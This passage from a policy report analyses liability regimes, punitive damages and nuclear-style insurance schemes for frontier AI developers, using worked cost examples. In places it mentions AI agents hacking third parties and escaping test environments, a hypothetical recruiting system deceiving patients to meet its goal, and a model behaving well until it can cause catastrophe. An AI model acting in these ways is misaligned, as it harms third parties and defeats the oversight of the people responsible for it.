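- A $200 million regime would cut it to 0.1%.

The cost to society is the price of the regime plus the expected harm. For example, the $10 million regime costs society $10 million plus 1% of $200 billion, or $2.01 billion. If the developer is strictly liable, it pays for the regime but can lose only its own $5 billion in damages, so its expected cost is $10 million plus 1% of $5 billion, or $60 million.

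| Safety regime | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Cost to a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| $10m | 1% | $2,010m | **$60m** |
| $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| $200m | 0.1% | **$400m** | $205m |

Society does best with the $200 million regime, but a strictly liable developer chooses the $10 million one. The $50 million regime would cost it $40 million more and reduce its expected liability by only $25 million.

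Negligence can produce a better result because a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Suppose courts require the $50 million regime. Complying costs a developer $50 million. Its best alternative is the $10 million regime, which has an expected cost of $60 million, so it complies.

The same reasoning fails if courts require the $200 million regime. Complying would cost the developer $200 million, while the $10 million regime has an expected cost of $60 million, including the risk of losing the whole company. The developer therefore spends only $10 million. Courts that required the best regime for society would get the weakest of the three, and expected costs to society would be $960 million higher than if they had required only the $50 million regime.

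Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes. His figures support this for the $50 million regime. But the incentive to adopt the $200 million regime is worth only $60 million, the most this developer would pay to avoid liability altogether.

Even the $50 million result depends on victims proving that the developer cut corners. If the developer thinks they have less than an 80% chance of proving it, the $10 million regime becomes cheaper again. Proving it may be hard after an incident that the developer itself didn't notice for days. A developer also has some reason not to run tests that would show how dangerous its model is.

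The $5 billion figure is far below the value of OpenAI or Anthropic, which are each worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In this example, a developer worth more than $30 billion would meet a negligence standard set at the $200 million regime, and one worth more than $37.5 billion would choose that regime even under strict liability. But a disaster could destroy much of an AI company's value, because that value depends on investors' hopes for future profits. Fear of losing it may still make the owners careful, but the victims can't collect it. The example is also realistic for smaller developers, and for a large company that puts its riskiest work in a separate subsidiary.

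A regulator can avoid the problem by requiring the $200 million regime before the test begins, provided the penalty for refusing is large enough. A fine of 3% of sales may be too small. If the $5 billion developer had yearly sales of $1 billion, its maximum fine would be $30 million. Even if the fine were certain, the $10 million regime would cost the developer only $90 million in total. The Commission's power to restrict access to the European market is a more serious threat.

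### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law holds AI developers to too low a standard. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, he proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. People who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas already face strict liability under that doctrine.

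To decide whether an activity belongs in this category, courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and its value to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, particularly if it can carry out cyberattacks on its own, but they warn that courts are quite hesitant to add new activities. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. An agent that escapes from its developer's computers therefore fits this doctrine better, and product liability worse, than a chatbot that a customer misuses.

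Weil mainly objects to negligence because courts usually ask whether the defendant skipped a particular precaution. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster. A court would be unlikely to find that building or running the system was itself negligent. Under strict liability, the developer would have to count the remaining risk as a cost, which gives it a reason to delay the project or invent a better precaution.

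Suppose a developer has taken all reasonable care, and running its new model still carries a 1% chance of a $3 billion accident. The expected harm is $30 million, and the developer expects to earn $20 million. Under negligence it goes ahead, because it won't owe anything for an accident that reasonable care couldn't prevent. Strict liability would deter it, because it would owe damages however careful it had been, and the expected damages exceed the expected earnings.

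Ramakrishnan's chief objection to strict liability is that whether the company should stop depends on benefits it can't charge for. Strict liability could also stop a chatbot from answering useful questions about medicines.

Economists usually reply that if an activity has benefits its producer can't capture, the government should subsidize those benefits instead of letting the producer impose risks on others without paying for them. They are right in principle, but legislatures rarely calculate subsidies that carefully, and judges can't grant them. The objection is strongest for models that millions of people use. It is much weaker for a badly contained experiment, because the developer could usually run the same experiment more safely and the public would lose little.

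Ramakrishnan's second objection is that strict liability would lead the $5 billion company to take less care than a well-chosen negligence standard would. In reply, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and using punitive damages in smaller cases to make them pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil argues that the weakness behind a future catastrophe will often cause lesser accidents first. For example, a company might use an AI system to recruit patients for a drug trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into joining, and some of them become ill. The company can compensate those patients, but the accident also shows that its system would deceive people to reach a goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might do much worse, and Weil would have the court add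 punitive damages for that larger risk.

Suppose that with the $10 million regime, the $5 billion developer can expect about 20 small accidents, each causing $1 million of harm, and has a 1% chance of causing the $200 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $2 billion, but the developer can lose only its $5 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is $50 million. Spreading the other $1.95 billion over the 20 accidents gives punitive damages of $97.5 million for each.

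Suppose the number of small accidents is proportional to the risk of disaster. The table shows the developer's total expected cost under strict liability with no punitive damages and with two levels of punitive damages.

| Safety regime | Small accidents | No punitive damages | $9m per accident | $97.5m per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $140m | $500m | $4,040m |
| $10m | 20 | **$80m** | $260m | $2,030m |
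| $50m | 10 | $85m | **$175m** | $1,060m |
| $200m | 2 | $207m | $225m | **$402m** |

With punitive damages of $97.5 million per accident, the developer chooses the $200 million regime. Its expected cost now equals the cost to society, and in most cases it can pay, because it owes the damages after each accident rather than all at once after the disaster.

US law does not currently allow awards like these. Weil would drop the usual requirement that the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, but the Constitution is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages are likely to be constitutional, and this one would be 97.5 times. In 2007, the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who aren't parties to the case. Weil's proposal concerns harm that hasn't happened yet, but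 most of the people who might suffer it wouldn't be parties either.

A smaller award would still help. In the column for $9 million per accident, the ratio is nine to one, which is probably near the constitutional limit. The developer then chooses the $50 million regime, as it would under a well-chosen negligence standard. Nobody has to prove that the developer was careless, though courts would still have to accept that a single-digit multiple is fair to a defendant that acted without malice.

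Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, and the number of small accidents that go with it. A regulator setting a safety standard, or a judge deciding what counts as reasonable care, needs to make a similar estimate. But a regulator can employ specialists and revise the figure, whereas a jury decides once, after hearing from a sympathetic victim.

A more serious problem is that punitive damages depend on somebody suing, and none of the organizations that OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents are known to have hacked seems to have sued. The prospect of a large award would encourage victims to sue, but would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents. Axios has mentioned reports of tens of thousands of possible incidents involving AI agents. A company facing damages of $97.5 million for each incident would be reluctant to disclose one,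 and many victims would never discover the intrusion. Weil's plan would therefore work much better alongside a duty to report incidents.

The plan also fails if no smaller accidents of the same kind come before the catastrophe. If a model behaves well until it has the chance to do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier cases in which to award damages.

### Companies with little left to lose

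Liability deters a company less as it runs out of money. Suppose a developer once worth $5 billion has fallen behind its competitors and is now worth $500 million. Rushing out a powerful new model without further testing would give it a 20% chance of getting back to $5 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster.

The gamble is an easy decision for the owners. Their expected gain is $900 million and their expected loss is $5 million, because they can lose only the $500 million they have left. The expected harm to everyone else is $2 billion. When the company was worth $5 billion, the same 1% risk would have meant an expected loss of $50 million for its owners, and they had much less to gain by taking it.

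Trout lists financial distress and the struggle to survive among the things that distort how much care a company takes. Competition can have a similar effect on a healthy company if its managers believe that only the leaders in AI will survive. Character.AI was losing money long before it went bankrupt, which shows that a well-known AI company can fall into financial distress, but not that it gambled on safety to survive.

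Large damages can make the problem worse. In the example above, 50 small accidents with awards of $97.5 million each would leave a $5 billion company with almost nothing to lose, just when its record showed that it most needed to be careful. A regulator could suspend the company's work at that point, which a court that only awards damages couldn't do.

Managers may also expect the government to rescue a company that has become too important to fail. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard." If investors think taxpayers will cover part of the bill, the company has even less reason to spend $200 million on safety.

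Customers also put pressure on a company, but mainly over accidents that hurt them. A business that loses its files to a faulty AI agent can switch to another supplier. When a test agent attacks a stranger's computers, the developer's customers may be unharmed and keep paying. Trout therefore sees less market discipline for accidents outside a product's normal use, and an escape from a test environment is one such accident.

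### When there is nobody left to compensate

After a $200 billion disaster, victims of the $5 billion developer would receive at most 2.5 cents for each dollar of harm. Someone with a $4 million claim would get $100,000, and less once bankruptcy lawyers and secured lenders were paid. The public would bear the rest, through uncompensated losses or government aid.

Some AI researchers fear far worse outcomes, including human extinction. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Lawsuits can't deter a disaster on that scale, because nobody would be able to sue afterward. There might be no working courts or solvent defendants, and perhaps no plaintiffs.

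A developer worth $5 billion loses the same amount of money in a $6 billion accident as in one that kills everybody, so liability gives it no extra financial reason to prevent the second. Its managers would still care about the difference, since they and their families would be among the dead. But their fear only helps if they believe the risk is real, and people who found AI companies may be more optimistic about it than most. Trout identifies overconfidence as a particular problem in a young industry with many new companies.

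In the worst cases, nobody could sue the developer after the harm. This is the best argument for Weil's attempt to collect damages early. It is also why negligence does so little here, since a negligence rule relies on the developer's fear of what a court will do afterwards.

### What the SAFE AI Act would add

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress that was still a discussion draft in early December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. It has one Republican backer.

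A rule like this suits the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI says it didn't intend the attack. The victim of a similar attack could sue without showing that the developer knowingly caused the intrusion. The final statute would have to cover models still in testing and purely financial losses to close the other gaps. A user who deliberately tells a model to attack somebody raises a different question, since the user then intends the model's action.

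Even if the draft were changed to impose strict liability for every unintended action, the $5 billion company would still choose the $10 million regime, because it couldn't pay $200 billion in damages even if Congress made it liable for them. Clearer liability would do more to prevent accidents that cost less than a company is worth, which probably includes everything that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are known to have done so far.

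For larger disasters, the more important parts of the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Evaluators could ask for stronger containment before a test starts, regardless of the company's assets and without waiting to hear from an outside company such as Hugging Face. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft in early 2027, they would not begin until the second half of 2028.

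## Nuclear power as a precedent: liability joined to insurance and licensing

In the 1950s, Congress faced the risk that a bad reactor accident could cost more than any power company could pay, a problem that frontier AI may now pose again. Utilities largely refused to build commercial plants without affordable insurance, which insurers wouldn't provide on their own. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and share the cost of one another's accidents, but also limits what they owe.

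### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. After an accident, the Act works like this:

1. **The plant's insurance pays, whoever was at fault.** Even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the money comes from the reactor owner's cover. Lawyers call this channelling liability to the operator. In the most serious accidents, owners must also give up most legal defenses, including the argument that they were careful.
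2. **Private insurers pay the first $500 million.** Every site must carry this much cover. In 2025, it cost a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year.
3. **All reactor owners share the next $15 billion.** Each owes an equal amount per reactor, up to about $158 million. They pay only after an accident, and there are 95 reactors in the scheme.
4. **The owners may pay a 5% surcharge.** This raises the total to about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).
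5. **Congress decides what happens above the cap.** It has committed to consider further relief, but not to pay any particular amount.

The system faced its worst test so far in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who left the area, paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, they had spent about $71 million, including legal costs. The owners of other reactors didn't have to contribute.

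A much larger accident would exhaust the money. In the $200 billion disaster from the previous section, $16.3 billion would give victims about 8 cents for each dollar of harm. That is more than the 2.5 cents they could get from a $5 billion AI company, but victims or taxpayers would still bear most of the loss.

The Act is also better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness. Suppose one careless owner causes $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay $500 million, and all the owners share the other $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. If the careless owner has one reactor, it pays 1% of the harm it caused, the same amount as a careful owner with one reactor.

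### Licences and inspections

Reactor owners have stronger reasons to be careful than the damages they might owe. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down an unsafe one before anybody is hurt. The agency licenses reactors, inspects them and enforces safety rules (Electric Energy Online, 2026). It also enforces the federal regulations that require insurance for each licensed power reactor (eCFR).

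The American nuclear record therefore can't show that liability works alone, and it can't easily show how much the insurers add to the regulator's work. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the $500 million, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. According to Trout, its ratings tend to agree with the regulator's reports.

Trout also cites a 1981 study that used the insurers' premiums to infer how much risk the insurers seemed to expect. The premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated one in 20,000 years. Later accident data fit the insurers' figure better. This is good evidence that insurers can take a rare danger seriously. But insurers also add a margin for uncertainty, so a high premium doesn't prove that they understood reactors better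 than the government did.

The reactor owners watch each other too, since an accident at one plant costs them money and can turn the public against all of them. They run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes what happened when a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A private inspector has more influence when a regulator can act on the inspector's findings.

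### Trout's insurance mandate for frontier developers

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes adapting this approach to AI. Developers would be strictly liable when their models cause a catastrophe, or easily could have. As with reactors, the developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout calls the scheme a complement to regulation, "not a substitute" for it.

The argument for insurance also applies to companies that could pay for an accident themselves. According to Trout's 2025 article, the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion loss, but competition and overconfidence may still make them careless. An insurer would charge them for the risk every year, before any accident.

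The article warns against a broad mandate that makes thousands of AI companies buy small policies. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude the worst disasters and wait for claims to teach them about the risk. Trout's preferred mandate is much narrower:

- It would cover only the few developers at the frontier, and only named catastrophic risks.
- Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more, with no exclusion for attacks on critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
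- A developer couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million, and even smaller policies might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with about 0.2% for a reactor owner. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if the developers refused. Either insurer would specialize in frontier AI and, without competitors, could keep the benefits of its own safety research.

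Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and could gain from rules that increase demand for it. Trout says AIUC did not fund the 2025 article, and the mandate the article recommends would favor a mutual or an industry pool over a start-up. Trout wrote the 2024 paper as an independent researcher.

Insurance also depends on liability, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) point out. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If a court decides that an online shop can't recover sales it lost to an escaped AI agent, the developer's insurer owes the shop nothing.

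### The insurer has to know who is careful

To see what insurance could add, suppose the developer worth $5 billion from the previous section must carry $20 billion of cover, which Trout considers about the most a single company can buy for any risk. The developer is strictly liable for a possible $200 billion disaster. If the disaster happens, the insurer pays $20 billion and the developer loses its $5 billion. The table compares a premium that matches the risk under each safety regime with a flat premium of $200 million. The developer's cost includes the safety regime, the premium and the expected loss of its own assets.

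| Safety regime | Chance of disaster | Cost with a matched premium | Cost with a flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $500m | $300m |
| $10m | 1% | $260m | **$260m** |
| $50m | 0.5% | **$175m** | $275m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $225m | $405m |

With a matched premium, the developer chooses the $50 million regime because better safety makes its insurance much cheaper. It would choose the $200 million regime only with more than $32.5 billion of cover. With a flat premium, it chooses the $10 million regime, as it would with no insurance.

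For smaller accidents, a flat premium can be worse than no insurance. A $5 billion company without insurance would have to pay for a $1 billion accident itself. If an insurer pays instead and doesn't raise the premium, the company loses much of its reason to prevent the accident. Insurers use deductibles and policy conditions to limit this moral hazard.

### What cyber insurance did for security

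Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, disagree with Trout mainly about whether AI premiums would reflect safety. Schwarcz is a law professor who studies insurance, and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy. They base their argument on insurance against hacking and data breaches.

In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand that market. The government hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to improve security. Insurers relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company saved little or nothing by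 improving its security.

They also lacked good data. Many victims never reported attacks, and hackers kept changing their methods. Insurers sometimes avoided collecting details because plaintiffs might use them against the insured company. A company may avoid studying harm to its own users for the same reason. A sudden increase in ransomware claims around 2020 surprised the industry. In 2022, ten years after the government's meeting, Congress ordered companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious attacks.

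Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit and argues that their nervousness helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers can refuse to cover a company until it takes a precaution, even if they can't price the remaining risk. Trout also points out that cyber insurance has mostly been profitable and attributes the surge in claims to the pandemic. But an insurer can profit from customers with poor security if it charges them enough, so profits are weak evidence that it made anyone safer.

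Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz describe a more general problem in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout summarizes. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million helping a customer cut its expected claims from $10 million a year to $5 million. A competitor that spent nothing can then take the customer by offering cover for slightly more than $5 million. Insurers may also find it cheaper to help customers avoid liability than to help them avoid accidents.

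Trout's mutual would address the objection about competition, and even these skeptics accept that specialized insurers and mutuals can reduce losses. But the risk would still be hard to measure. Like nuclear power, frontier AI would give an insurer a few large customers that it could study closely, but the technology changes more like software than like a reactor. The developers' engineers could help a mutual judge the risk, but they would be judging companies that they work for or compete with, and those companies would own the insurer.

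The cyber evidence is therefore a strong argument against expecting ordinary insurers to make AI safe, and a weaker one against Trout's specialized insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require incident reports, audits and tests. A mutual insurer would need much of the same information, so a legislature that isn't sure who is right could start with those requirements.

### Who insures AI in late 2026

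Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". A company with such a policy may be covered, but it might have to go to court to find out. That is changing. In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard forms for US insurers introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

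More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American, Fairfax Financial and AIG. Regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. Approved insurers may exclude AI but don't have to, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. Berkley's proposed exclusion is especially broad, applying to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint.

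Insurers have already avoided one large set of the claims discussed in this report without relying on an AI exclusion. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction suits. Meta can pay for its own defense, and doing so may make it more careful. But when a small company loses its coverage, it may be unable to pay the people it harmed.

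The leading developers have little insurance compared with the harm they might cause:

| Cover | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, as reported in October 2025 | Up to $300m |
| Specialist AI policies | Up to $25m–$50m per customer |
| Required private insurance at one nuclear site | $500m |
| Price-Anderson total for one accident | About $16.3bn |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it doesn't put an outsider in charge of judging the risk. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the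 company also warns investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise.

In May 2026, Abraham and another insurance law scholar, Catherine Sharkey, called the worries about insurability "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. Some specialist insurers also impose safety conditions. AIUC, for instance, requires customers to pass an audit of their AI agents, with new tests every quarter. These are good signs for everyday losses, but a $50 million policy would cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe.

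A July 2026 report led by AIUC, with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches a version of Price-Anderson for AI. Private insurance would cover about $500 million, and an industry pool would add tens of billions. CSIS wants Congress to prepare federal support above those two layers, but to wait for better data on losses before setting it up. CSIS also recommends licensing independent organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored CSIS's research, developed that idea.

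### Where AI differs from a reactor

**The number of operators.** Ninety-five reactors share the $15 billion pool, but if five frontier developers had to provide the same amount, each would owe $3 billion. They would also have to pay just after a disaster had frightened investors away from AI, whereas a power company's customers still need electricity after an accident. Tens of thousands of businesses build products on those developers' models. CSIS points out that one defect could cause losses at thousands of these businesses at once, while a reactor accident happens at a known site. Price-Anderson's cap applies to each accident, so an AI version would need a rule for deciding whether those losses count as one accident or thousands.

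Insurers had almost no accident records for commercial reactors in 1957 either. But a reactor runs for decades, so inspectors can return to the same machine and learn from it, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Trout finds that insurers do fairly well with dangers they have recognized but can't measure precisely, and badly with those they never considered, such as the scale of the September 11 attacks. Nobody knows how many of AI's dangers insurers have not yet considered.

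The nuclear precedent is harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can download them, remove the safeguards and pass on copies. The developer can't shut those copies down, and its insurer can't inspect them. Making the developer alone liable would also protect whoever removed the safeguards from liability, unless the law made an exception. If that person were liable instead, victims might be left with a defendant who has no money and no insurance.

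Radiation can cross borders, and the United States belongs to a treaty that would provide up to about $57 million in additional compensation for victims of a nuclear accident in the United States. That is very little, but AI has no comparable treaty. Congress could make American developers insure against foreign claims, such as one over the data OpenAI's agents took from Australian government websites. But it would have much less power over a foreign developer whose model caused a disaster in the United States.
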